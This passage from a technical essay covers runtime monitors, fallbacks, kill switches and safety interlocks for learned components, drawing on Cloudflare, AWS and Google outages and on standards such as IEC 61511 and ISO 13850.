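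After a switch, someone has to decide when the learned controller may return. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the simple controller in traditional Simplex keeps control permanently. They add a way to return control to the learned controller and retrain it on its mistakes. If control returns as soon as the danger passes, the system may switch rapidly back and forth, which can wear out machinery. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs that wait for a separate release condition, such as a clear flight path or a person's approval, before returning control.

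### When no fallback is safe

Simplex needs a fallback that can keep the system safe for as long as necessary. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane cannot, so its fallback may have to fly circles in clear air. A spacecraft may need an orbit that stays away from other craft. Even a good fallback can be dangerous at the wrong moment. For example, the F-16 system must not pull up during landing or refuelling, or while equipment it depends on has failed.

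For some tasks, no fixed action is safe for everyone. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies ideas from robot safety to language models used for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. A stock reply is a poor default in these settings because a reply that supports one person can harm another. Abruptly ending a conversation with someone in distress may also do harm. In the paper's system, a second model reviews each proposed reply against the conversation so far and can block it, request another or steer the conversation elsewhere. The system offers no absolute guarantee, because it can misjudge a person's state and social norms are hard to turn into tests.

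A system can also create its fallback when the need arises. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes FORTRESS, which uses large general-purpose AI models to generate recovery plans for robots in real time and accepts plans that avoid known failure states. This helps in situations that nobody planned for, but nobody can examine the fallback in advance, and FORTRESS may accept a plan that leads to a failure state nobody has recorded.

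*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) presents a stricter way to use an unproven fallback, and proves that checks during operation can replace the usual advance proof of the fallback's safety. In a case study with groups of F-16s, the method provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks in control sometimes produced unsafe commands.

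A fallback can also be safe but needed so often that operators should question how much the learned component adds. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a learned controller for a local electricity network switches to a conventional optimization program when its uncertainty is too high. At one setting, the program ran in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from broken network limits in critical situations. A looser setting reduced its use to 61.5% of episodes and the share of cost removed to 88.0%.

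Hobbs and colleagues advise against this approach if a simple controller can do the job, since the monitor and switch add cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) similarly argues that, although companies do run learned components in production computer systems, a mediocre but robust rule often beats a model that is excellent on its training data and unpredictable elsewhere.

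Designers often describe a fallback without showing that it works. *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (2025), a review of software that plans work with learned models, found that studies reported fallbacks and human intervention more often than evidence of complete, timely recovery. One study it covers defined a backup procedure that was never needed in its tests. A test that forces the fallback to run, as SOL's does, is more informative.

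### Guardrails for operating systems and networks

Engineers still use Simplex as a last layer of protection. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for learned controllers of physical machines, because testing before deployment cannot cover every situation. For operating systems, though, engineers rarely have an equivalent of the stopping-distance formula. Saxena, Chen and colleagues argue in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (2025) that accurate models of an operating system are hard to build, so engineers have to watch its behaviour as it runs.

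Saxena and colleagues criticize SOL for tying each check to one agent. Several learned components may together slow down memory access, and no single agent's check would capture that problem. SOL also requires developers to write every check as a program. Saxena and colleagues instead propose short rules, separate from the models, that state when to check, what must be true and what to do otherwise. Software would turn these rules into monitors inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. When a rule is broken, a monitor could log the problem, replace the model with an older policy, retrain it, or slow down or end other tasks to free resources.

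One example is a guardrail for LinnOS, a learned component that predicts whether a solid-state drive will respond slowly, so that the system can send the request to another copy of the data. If the model wrongly predicts a fast response, the request goes to a slow drive. The guardrail checks the rate of these mistakes once a second and switches the model off if it exceeds 5%. In a test, the average response time improved after the guardrail switched the model off.

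The example rule has no way to turn the model back on. Once the model is off, it makes no more mistakes of this kind, so the rate can't show whether it has improved. Letting the disabled model keep predicting, as SOL does, would provide that evidence. Saxena and colleagues also warn that guardrails can interfere with one another. Correcting one violation may cause a second, and correcting the second may bring back the first.

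Limits on a model's output are simpler, and they work even when nobody understands why the model went wrong. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) tests language models that manage a load balancer. The models can change each server's share of the traffic or drain a server (stop sending it new work). Fixed rules limit the size of each change and allow only one drain per decision cycle.

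These rules intervened in 1.63% of all decision steps. In 62 steps, a model proposed draining two or three servers at once, which could have turned one server's fault into a wider outage. The problems were concentrated in a few models, and some of the best never broke a rule, so a low average intervention rate can hide a model that constantly needs guardrails.

Researchers have also begun to derive such limits from data. REGUARD, the system in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026), records how a learned network controller behaves in normal conditions and uses percentiles of those records as thresholds. It then learns rules that each link a combination of unusual readings, such as packet loss above the normal 95th percentile, to one specific correction. The controller otherwise operates as usual, so the operator keeps more of the controller's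 benefit than with a full switch to a fallback.

### Alarms that allow continuous checking

Frequent checks raise the risk of unwanted trips, as in Ash's case, and the LinnOS guardrail checks 86,400 times a day. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose false-alarm rate stays within a fixed limit no matter how often it checks during a run.

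Their monitor tests a barrier certificate, which is a mathematical argument that a system will probably stay safe. The certificate gives each state x a number B(x) that is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe region. If B is never expected to rise from one step to the next, the probability that a system starting at x₀ ever leaves the safe region is at most B(x₀). For example, if B(x₀) is 0.05, the risk is at most 5%. But a certificate learned from data may be wrong from the start or stop being valid when conditions change.

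The monitor in effect bets against the certificate. Its score M starts at 1, and before each step it chooses a stake λ from what it has seen so far. The score then changes as follows:

M(next) = M × (1 + λ × change in B).

With a stake of 4, a rise in B from 0.20 to 0.25 increases the score by 20%, and a fall to 0.15 reduces it by 20%. The stake grows when B has recently been rising. If the certificate is valid, the score cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching 1/α is at most α. With α set to 0.1, an alarm at a score of 10 has at most a 10% chance of being triggered falsely in each run. The score resets for each run, so an operator who wants to limit the chance of a false alarm across many runs needs a smaller α.

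On a benchmark with a valid certificate and a 5% limit, the worst of 1,000 starting states produced alarms in 0.9% of runs. An alarm does not mean that an accident is imminent. On another benchmark, where an added disturbance made the certificate invalid, 47% of runs raised an alarm but none left the safe region.

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on π0.5, a learned policy that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The robot arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack, and a run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. Of the six faults they introduced, three rotated the arm's movement commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, one combined the 90-degree rotation with a motor that ignored small commands, and two pushed the hand with a constant force. They tested each fault from ten starting positions per task,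 for a total of 180 faulty runs. When the monitor raised an alarm, the system set the motion command to zero and locked the joints.

| Result in 180 faulty runs | No stop | Stop at the alarm | Updated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 46.11% | 10.56% | 0.56% |
| Task completed | 6.67% | 5.56% | 56.11% |

The stop reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19. In one wine-bottle run, the alarm came at step 154; without the stop, the arm left the workspace at step 206. In some of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. Faults this fast also need a simpler check, such as a hard limit on the arm's position.

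The researchers lowered the alarm threshold early in each run because a missed exit has serious consequences on a robot. The threshold started at about 3.7 and rose to 10. By their formula, the lower starting value raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. None of the fault-free runs raised an alarm. With a constant threshold of 10, 22.22% of the faulty runs were still unsafe despite the stop.

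Stopping the arm did not help it finish its task, and completed runs fell from 12 to 10. The monitor raised an alarm in 137 runs, so at least 54 of those would have stayed inside the workspace anyway. Stopping them lost little because the faults had already made most tasks impossible. If a faulty component could still do useful work, the same number of stops would lose much more.

Completion rose to 101 of 180 runs only after the researchers used the recorded runs to correct the policy's movements. They tested the correction on the same faults and starting positions, so it may work less well on new faults.

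## How a disable command reaches the component

The monitor in the robot-arm tests could lock the joints directly. In a distributed system, the person or program that decides to disable a component often has to send a command across a network that may be failing. Someone with the right permissions changes a stored setting, each machine receives or looks up the new value, and the software on that machine acts on it. If any of these steps fails, the component keeps running.

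Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends that engineers identify a "big red button" before a risky change, meaning a simple action that reverses whatever is causing trouble. One Google engineer narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it. Unplugging a machine requires no login or working network, but it only helps if someone who knows to do it is next to the machine.

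### Local files, polled endpoints and pushed settings

Cloudflare sells a program, the Cloudflare One Client, that runs on employees' computers and sends their traffic through a tunnel to Cloudflare. If Cloudflare's network fails, a customer may want to close every tunnel without Cloudflare's help. Cloudflare's *Emergency Disconnect* describes two switches that the customer controls locally. The same switches would work for an adaptive component, although the client is not one.

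One switch is a small file with a single true-or-false setting, stored at a fixed location on each computer. Only an administrator can change it, by hand or with a management tool that writes the file to many computers. The client responds to a change within 30 seconds. If the file is missing, the client operates normally, and if the file is unreadable, it logs an error and changes nothing.

The other switch is a web server, run by the customer, that publishes the same setting. Each client polls the server, fetching the setting at a regular interval such as once a minute. Clients contact the server by its numeric address, so the switch still works when DNS, the internet's naming system, fails. They also check the server's certificate against a fingerprint the customer has already registered, which makes it hard for an impostor to disconnect the company.

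A shorter polling interval makes this switch faster but puts more load on the server. If 60,000 computers each poll once a minute, the server receives 1,000 requests a second. Polling every ten seconds would raise that to 6,000, and nearly all the responses would report no change.

A fleet-wide push avoids this load because a central system sends a value only when it changes. Cloudflare uses a push system, Quicksilver, to send settings to its servers in hundreds of cities.

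| | Local file | Polled endpoint | Fleet-wide push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Up to 30 seconds | Up to one polling interval | Seconds |
| Reach | One computer, or many with a management tool | Every client that can reach the endpoint | Every connected machine |
| Depends on | Administrator access to the computer | The customer's server and the route to it | The central system and its login tools |
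| If the machine is cut off | The switch still works | The client keeps its last state | The machine misses the command |

Customers can combine the file and the endpoint with a third switch in Cloudflare's dashboard. Any one of the three can disconnect the clients, but all three must indicate normal operation before the clients reconnect. This reduces the risk that clients stay connected when they should disconnect, but one forgotten file can keep a computer disconnected after the emergency.

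An administrator can test whether the trouble is over by issuing a code that exempts one user on one device for a limited time. Cloudflare does not log disconnections that come from the file or the endpoint, because its systems are not involved in them. The customer has to collect those records from the computers.

### Machines that miss the command

A client that cannot reach the endpoint, or receives an invalid reply, keeps its current state. A broken endpoint therefore cannot disconnect a whole company by accident. But a laptop that loses contact before the customer sets the switch will keep its tunnel open, and one that has already disconnected can be left unable to reconnect if the endpoint then fails. Administrators can reconnect these clients by turning the feature off in Cloudflare's dashboard or through their device-management system. As a last resort, they can reset the computers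 one at a time.

An alternative is to give each machine a permission that expires unless a central service renews it. A machine that loses contact then stops by itself, but so does every healthy machine if the central service fails. Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual machines, had a similar problem in October 2025. It uses expiring leases to keep track of its physical servers, though not to disable them. A management system must check each server every few minutes to maintain its lease, and EC2 starts no new virtual machines on a server without one. AWS reported that these checks depended on the database service that had lost its addresses. Leases gradually expired across the region for more than two and a half hours. Existing virtual machines kept running, but customers could not start new ones on healthy servers whose leases had expired.

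Expiring permissions make most sense for a component that could do serious harm while out of contact, if its fallback is adequate for as long as the central service is down. The operator can also revoke an AI agent's credentials, so that other systems refuse its requests even if the agent never receives the disable command.

### The outage of 5 December 2025

In early December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall inspects the body of each web request in memory, and engineers were raising the amount it could hold from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. While gradually releasing this change, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at that moment and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so they turned it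 off with a kill switch.

Cloudflare (2025) published an account of what followed on the same day. Each firewall rule has a filter that selects traffic and an action such as "block", "log" or "skip". The "execute" action runs another set of rules, and the testing tool used it to run rules that were not yet public. The kill switch makes the firewall skip a chosen rule. Engineers had used it successfully in earlier incidents and followed the written procedure this time, but they had never before applied the switch to an "execute" rule.

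The firewall correctly skipped the rule. A later step collected the results and, for every "execute" rule, tried to write to an object that exists only if the rule has run. The object was missing, so the program raised an error and visitors received an error page. The bug had been in the code for years.

The command went out at 08:47 through the global configuration system, which does not roll changes out gradually, and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. Staff reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal a minute later. The bug affected customers who used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules on the older version of its traffic-handling software. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic, and almost every request to their sites failed for 25 minutes. The newer version, written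 in a different programming language, did not have the bug.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly favours kill switches, because staff need ways to change a running system when it behaves unexpectedly. It adds that every reliability feature makes a system more complex and can cause unforeseen failures. Cloudflare's account of the outage names only four actions and two software versions, so eight tests would have covered every pairing, and one would probably have exposed the bug.

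### How the November outage differed

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November began when the bot classifier's feature file was updated automatically, without anyone giving a command. Cloudflare distributes these updates quickly so that the classifier can keep up with attackers' changing tactics.

The cause was also much harder to find. Prince explains that a database query generated a new file every five minutes, and the file was bad only if the query ran on a part of the database that engineers had already updated. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which made the team suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time.

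The first errors reached customers at 11:28, but the team was not confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. It distributed a good file 53 minutes later. A kill switch for the classifier could have saved most of those 53 minutes. In the two hours before that, it would have helped only if someone had been willing to try it without knowing the cause. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* recommends building controls for such cases that relieve many kinds of problems, because that is easier than making diagnosis faster. Cloudflare's team used one such mitigation at 13:05, when it switched two affected services to an older version of the traffic-handling software that had the same fault but did less damage.

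After its outage in November, Cloudflare planned to add more global kill switches. Seventeen days after that outage, a global kill switch caused its next outage. Cloudflare therefore needed a safer way to operate the switches as well as more of them.

### Gradual rollout and the last good settings

Cloudflare made the repairs its top priority and announced in May that they were complete (Cloudflare, 2026). The main addition is Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change and releases it in stages while monitoring network health. If the measurements get worse, Snapstone automatically reverses the change. It can handle data files like the one in November and control flags like the one in December. Cloudflare says its internal configuration changes "in most cases" no longer reach the whole network instantly.

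Engineers have also begun dividing services into independent copies for different groups of customers. Workers, which runs customers' programs on Cloudflare's network, has a separate copy for non-paying customers, which gets new releases first. Releases can still be frequent under this arrangement. The Workers team started more than 50 in one seven-day period.

Another repair changed how servers handle settings they cannot use. Where possible, they now fail stale, meaning they keep using the last settings that worked. If a server has no such settings, it either fails open, letting traffic through with reduced protection, or fails closed, blocking it. Each team chose in advance whether its servers would fail open or closed. The bot classifier would keep using its old file, or let traffic through if it had none.

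A component that fails stale keeps using an old feature file, which becomes less accurate as bots change. A firewall admits attacks if it fails open and takes its customers' sites offline if it fails closed. Failing stale would not have prevented the December outage, because the kill-switch command was valid and the fault was in the code that handled its effects. Only a test or a gradual release would have caught that fault.

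A default value can also block traffic by accident, as the bot score of zero did for some customers in November. Cloudflare concluded that its default should have been a score that lets traffic pass.

AWS found a similar gap in its customer support site during the October outage. Engineers had designed the site to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond. The system returned invalid data instead, so the site never used the bypass and locked out legitimate users for almost three hours.

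### What a slower switch costs

Releasing a disable command gradually lets the component keep doing harm on machines the command has not yet reached. Suppose the command goes to 1% of machines, then 10%, then all of them, with a five-minute check after each of the first two steps. The component keeps running on 99% of machines for five minutes and on 90% for another five, which is equivalent to running on the whole fleet for 9.45 minutes.

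The delay does as much damage as 4.7 minutes of total outage if the component ruins half of all requests, but less than six seconds' worth if it ruins one in a hundred. The December outage broke 28% of traffic for 25 minutes, which is equivalent to seven minutes of total outage. Assuming that the first check would catch a command as bad as December's, the delay is worthwhile for the milder fault if more than about one command in 75 would go that wrong, and for the severe fault only if about two in three would.

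Operators therefore need a fast route for disable commands that stop severe harm and a gradual one for all others. The testing tool that Cloudflare turned off in December was not harming customers, so a command that took an hour would not have hurt them. Cloudflare's review concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

Gergely argues in *The Pulse* that gradual release slows down every deployment and takes a lot of work to build, so smaller companies may be better off without it. Automatic checks also stop some harmless releases. Cloudflare reports that when one of its configuration pipelines halts after a failure, all other changes in it wait until a person finds the cause. An urgent disable command should therefore not have to wait behind an unrelated failed update.

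Testing the disable switch beforehand reduces the need to choose between speed and caution. If staff regularly disable each component on a few machines, they can send an emergency command faster because the same operation has already worked. These tests take effort, and they have to cover the same type of rule and software version that the emergency will involve.

### Getting in during an outage

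In the December outage, the bad command and its reversal each took about a minute to spread, but 21 minutes passed between the declaration of the incident and the reversal. Cloudflare says that in both outages its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, but it does not say how much delay this caused. The company protects its internal tools with its own security products, so when those products fail, staff can lose access to the controls needed to repair them.

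Customers had the same problem in November. Cloudflare's dashboard login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human. Turnstile was down, so customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings to avoid the outage. In the AWS outage, many customers could not sign in to the management console for about an hour and a half.

"Break glass" procedures give selected staff extra permissions in an emergency. Before the repairs, only a handful of people at Cloudflare could use these procedures, which gave access to few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts. On 7 April 2026, after exercises in small teams, more than 200 people took part in a drill across the engineering department. An attacker could also exploit each extra way in, so the operator has to protect it as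 carefully as the normal login.

Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage in which engineers had not tried their rollback procedures in a test environment, and flaws in those procedures made the outage longer. Google now requires thorough testing of rollback procedures before large-scale tests of its systems.

### When the switch works but recovery overloads the system

On 12 June 2025 a faulty update disrupted Google Cloud around the world. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorized and within its quota. Two weeks earlier, engineers had added a new quota check to it. They released the code region by region, but no policy used the new check yet, so the code containing the bug never ran during the release.

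At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control tried to read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

The new check had a red button that could turn it off everywhere, but it had no feature flag. With a flag, the check would have been off by default, and engineers would have turned it on gradually, starting with internal projects. Google believes this would have exposed the bug before it reached customers. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) describes the arrangement as surprising, since engineers elsewhere usually use feature flags to implement red buttons.

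Staff found the cause within ten minutes. The code already had a switch to disable the faulty check, but the switch was not ready to roll out for about 25 minutes, and the rollout was complete within 40. Going from diagnosis to full shutdown took about half an hour.

Smaller regions then recovered, but in some larger ones so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not built in randomized exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure. For example, 6,000 copies that each read the database once would send it 3,000 reads a second if they all did so within two seconds, but an average of ten a second if they spread the reads randomly over ten minutes. Google's engineers had to slow the restarts by hand and send some traffic to other databases. The largest affected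 region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

The outage also disabled Google's public status page, so the company did not post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers who ran their monitoring on Google Cloud lost that too. Google plans to make Service Control fail open, so that a broken check no longer blocks requests, and to copy policy data to its regions in stages.

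AWS had a similar surge in October. When the database service came back at 2:25 a.m., EC2's management system tried to renew the leases on all its servers at once. There were so many that renewals timed out before finishing, which added more to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and its engineers had no established procedure for it. After trying several other fixes, they limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted selected management machines to clear their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, about three hours after the original fault ended. AWS is now building tests of this recovery process.

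### Stopping automation that removes too much

The renewed leases created a backlog of network settings, which caused the false health-check failures that led engineers to disable automatic failover. During the four and a half hours it was off, the load balancers kept healthy machines in service, but they could not have failed over automatically if a whole data centre had broken down. Engineers accepted this smaller risk because the automation was doing definite harm.

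AWS plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. The automation could then stay on to handle ordinary failures, and a wave of false alarms would do less damage.

The worldwide shutdown of the two DNS programs was a different kind of decision because it included regions where the DNS fault had not occurred. AWS ran three independent copies of the program that installs address plans, each in a separate group of data centres. The flaw lay in how the copies interacted, so running more of them gave no protection, and every region that used the same design was at risk. AWS said it would also add checks against incorrect plans before turning the programs back on.

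The repair programme at Cloudflare also produced automation that removed too much. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces them to other networks so that traffic can reach them. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an attempt to replace a risky manual process for removing prefixes with an automatic task. The task was supposed to request a list of prefixes awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank, received a list of all the customers' prefixes, and began to delete them.

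The task started at 17:56 and ran until an engineer stopped it at 18:46. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes. It had not reached the rest because it worked through the list gradually. Stopping the task did not restore what it had deleted, and full restoration took until 23:03. SOL's CleanUp function addresses this problem by restoring the server as well as killing the agent.

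Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. The task withdrew an average of 22 prefixes a minute, so a hypothetical limit of 100 withdrawn prefixes would have stopped it in less than five minutes. The limit would have to allow legitimate bulk removals, perhaps by requiring a person to approve them.

Many customers could restore their prefixes by announcing them again through the dashboard, but others could not because the task had also removed settings that the dashboard needed. Laravel (2026), whose hosting service relies on Cloudflare, tried at about 19:40 and found its prefixes locked in a withdrawn state that only Cloudflare could change. Its customers waited more than two hours longer. The dashboard depended on data that Cloudflare held and had damaged, even though it looked like a local control.

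## Missed trips, unwanted trips and the design of safety interlocks

Laravel's staff knew that their customers were offline and lacked only a working control. Often an operator has a working switch but can't be sure the alarm is real. Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades when designing interlocks, which are safety devices that prevent an action or force a machine or process into a safe state when a condition is not met. Their methods work best when failure rates are known and stable, which is seldom true of adaptive components.

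### How likely a fault must be

An alarm rarely proves that a component is faulty, so the operator has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability of a fault, C_off the cost of a needless shutdown and C_harm the cost of leaving a faulty component on. Disabling the component has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_off, because the shutdown is a waste only if the component was healthy. Leaving it on has an expected cost of p × C_harm. Disabling is therefore cheaper when

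p > C_off / (C_off + C_harm).

Suppose a needless switch to the fixed table costs Ash $1,000 in lost sales, while leaving a faulty router on costs $19,000. The threshold for switching the router off is then a fault probability of 1,000 / (1,000 + 19,000), or 5%. At a 6% chance of a fault, Ash should switch it off, even though the router will turn out to be healthy 94 times in 100. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%.

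C_harm should include only damage that the switch can still prevent. C_off keeps growing until the component is back in service, which may be long after the alarm. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a trade website's tally of sudden reactor shutdowns in the United States, reports that over the last five years reactors took about 11 days on average to return to full power. Some of that time was presumably spent on repairs that the reactors needed anyway.

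### Why most alarms can be false

When faults are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a component is faulty in one check out of 10,000, and its monitor detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of healthy checks. In a million checks, the monitor would raise 99 alarms for the 100 faulty checks and about 1,000 for the 999,900 healthy ones. Only about 9% of the alarms would be real.

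Staff who investigate these alarms will find nothing wrong ten times out of eleven, and may start to ignore them. But the chance that an alarm is real, about 9%, is above Ash's threshold of 5%, so a single alarm would justify switching off the router. One alarm from this monitor is enough if a missed trip does more than about ten times as much harm as an unwanted one.

An operator with a higher threshold can wait for several alarms in a row, as Fairhurst's network breakers do. The table shows the benefit of waiting if a fault lasts through all the checks.

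| Alarms in a row | Share real, if errors are independent | Share real, if false alarms tend to repeat | Faults caught at the first opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 99% |
| 2 | 99% | 16% | 98% |
| 3 | 99.999% | 28% | 97% |

If errors are independent, the second alarm removes nearly all the doubt, but requiring repeated alarms delays the trip. If the checks are ten seconds apart, the third alarm comes 20 seconds after the first. Over a million checks, waiting for the third alarm avoids about 1,000 unwanted trips and lets about 100 real faults run 20 seconds longer. That is worthwhile unless letting a real fault run 20 seconds longer does more harm than ten unwanted trips.

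The third column is based on a 50% chance that one false alarm will be followed by another at the next check. This could happen if a gauge has drifted and reads too high every time. After three alarms in a row, the chance that the fault is real is then only 28%. Reading the same drifted gauge again adds little information, so engineers often install several sensors.

### Voting between sensors

Process plants and reactors commonly combine parallel sensors by a fixed rule, which engineers call voting. A one-of-two system trips if either sensor signals danger, a two-of-two system trips only if both do, and a two-of-three system trips if at least two do.

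Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of signalling a false one. One-of-two misses a danger only if both sensors miss it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. However, either sensor can cause an unwanted trip, so that chance almost doubles to 1.99%. Two-of-two has the same figures the other way round. In a two-of-three system, either mistake requires at least two sensors to err together:

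3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. Suppose instead that 5% of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects all of them, such as a technician calibrating them against the same faulty reference. The 5% is illustrative, and the real share depends on the plant. The shared cause alone contributes 5% of 1%, or 0.05%, which is more than the two-of-three figure.

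| Trip rule | Missed, independent | Unwanted, independent | Missed, 5% shared | Unwanted, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.06% | 1.94% |
| Two of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.94% | 0.06% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.08% |

Adding more sensors of the same kind cannot bring the risk below 0.05%. To get below that, the engineer has to reduce the shared cause, for example by using sensors that work on different principles.

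Sensors can also fail silently and stay broken until the next test. *IEC 61511:2016*, an online reference page about the plant safety standard of that name, gives approximate formulas for the average chance of a missed trip. If λ is the rate of dangerous, undetected failures and T is the time between tests, the chance is λT/2 for one sensor, (λT)²/3 for one-of-two and (λT)² for two-of-three.

For a sensor that fails this way once in 50 years and is tested every year, the three chances are 1%, 0.013% and 0.04%. Testing twice as often would halve the first figure and divide the other two by four, but it would not remove common causes of failure. The page adds that valves fail this way most often and are the hardest parts to test. Having three working sensors is little use if the one valve they control is stuck.

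### What plant engineers write down

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61511, a standard for the sensors, logic and valves that bring a dangerous process to a safe state. The first edition, IEC (2003), grades each safety function by its chance of failing when needed. Level 1 allows a chance of 1% to 10%, and each higher level divides that range by ten, reaching 0.001% to 0.01% at level 4. IEC describes level 4 functions as rare in the process industry and tells engineers to avoid them where practicable, for example by making the process itself safer. The second edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), like the first, covers these systems from specification to maintenance.

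The probability that a safety function fails when needed means little without the demand rate, which is how often the process needs the function. If a plant needs a shutdown once in ten years, a 1% chance of failure leads to one missed trip in 1,000 years on average. If an adaptive component goes wrong every week, the same 1% leads to one missed trip about every two years.

The standard therefore requires engineers to state the expected demand rate, the response time, the trip points, the safe state and the time between tests. They must also set a maximum rate of unwanted trips and specify how to shut the system down manually, reset it and clear any bypass. Ash's disable condition has a signal, a limit and a fallback, but Ash never decided how many unwanted trips to accept or who could override the condition.

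The IEC limits how much engineers may rely on the ordinary control system that runs the process. Unless they build that system to the safety standard, they may not assume that its dangerous failures are rarer than one in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), or that it reduces a risk by a factor of ten or more. A fault in the control system may itself create the danger, and similar equipment in the safety system could fail from the same cause.

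Engineers must assess whether protective layers are independent, diverse and physically separate. IEC's example of a common cause of failure is a material that plugs both the relief valves and the sensors. Ash's router and its monitor would also have had a common cause of failure if both had read Birch's published response times.

The safety system can also detect its own faults. Kenexis, a consultancy, explains in its *Functional Safety Podcast* that the plant can then either shut down or keep running while staff repair the part and use other measures to compensate. With two-of-three voting, the plant can count a broken sensor as a vote to trip, which leaves a one-of-two system. If it ignores the sensor instead, both remaining sensors must vote to trip, so the chance of a missed trip rises from 0.03% with all three sensors to 1.99%.

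### Emergency stops and manual reset

An interlock acts automatically, whereas a person starts an emergency stop, typically by pressing a red button. The international standard ISO 13850 covers emergency stops. According to *Safety of machinery*, a summary by the standards seller iTeh Standards, the stop must be triggered by a single human action, be available at all times, and override other functions without weakening other protection. Each button must also have a clearly marked span of control, meaning the machines or parts of machines it stops.

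Another standard, IEC 60204-1, deals with the electrical equipment of machines and distinguishes three ways of stopping. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, describes them as follows:

- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

Emergency stops use the first two categories. Cutting power at once can be dangerous if a machine needs it to brake or to hold a load. Killing a software process outright can also cause harm, as when killing the agent would have left customers' cores on loan. Ash let its disabled router keep calculating, which resembles category 2. Such a router could still cause harm if the switch did not fully remove its control over traffic.

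An emergency stop must stay in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine, which takes a separate command. *Intended resetting*, by the emergency switch maker IDEC, quotes the rule that a person must reset the stop intentionally by disengaging the device. When a customer wanted to reset several machines from a central control room, the safety equipment company Pilz answered that staff may reset a stop only at the device where someone triggered it, and only after removing the hazard.

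This rule puts the person who resets the stop near the machine, where they are more likely to notice somebody still inside it. Being near a server reveals little about what its software is doing, so an equivalent rule for a distributed system would require the operator who tripped a component to clear the trip, after checking measurements from its own part of the system. A central service could then ask Ash to restart its router but could not restart it directly.

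### What reactor records show

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps unusually complete records of trips. Its *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines a scram, or reactor trip, as the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by the rapid insertion of control rods. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023), written for the NRC, classifies unplanned trips from 1988 to 2022. The largest category, "general transients", covers trips whose initial cause did not directly impair the systems that remove heat from the reactor after shutdown.

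There were 3,007 general transients in 3,125 reactor-years of operation, or 0.96 per reactor-year. In 2022 there were 34 in 86 reactor-years, or 0.40 per reactor-year. The other categories had only seven events that year, five of them losses of the main water supply to the steam system.

This category includes turbine failures and manual shutdowns as well as spurious trips, so it is not a direct count of unwanted trips. A turbine failure may be a good reason to stop a reactor whose cooling still works. The records also leave out missed trips, because they include an event only if the reactor tripped. They show that reactors now trip less often, but not whether reactors have become more likely to trip when they should.

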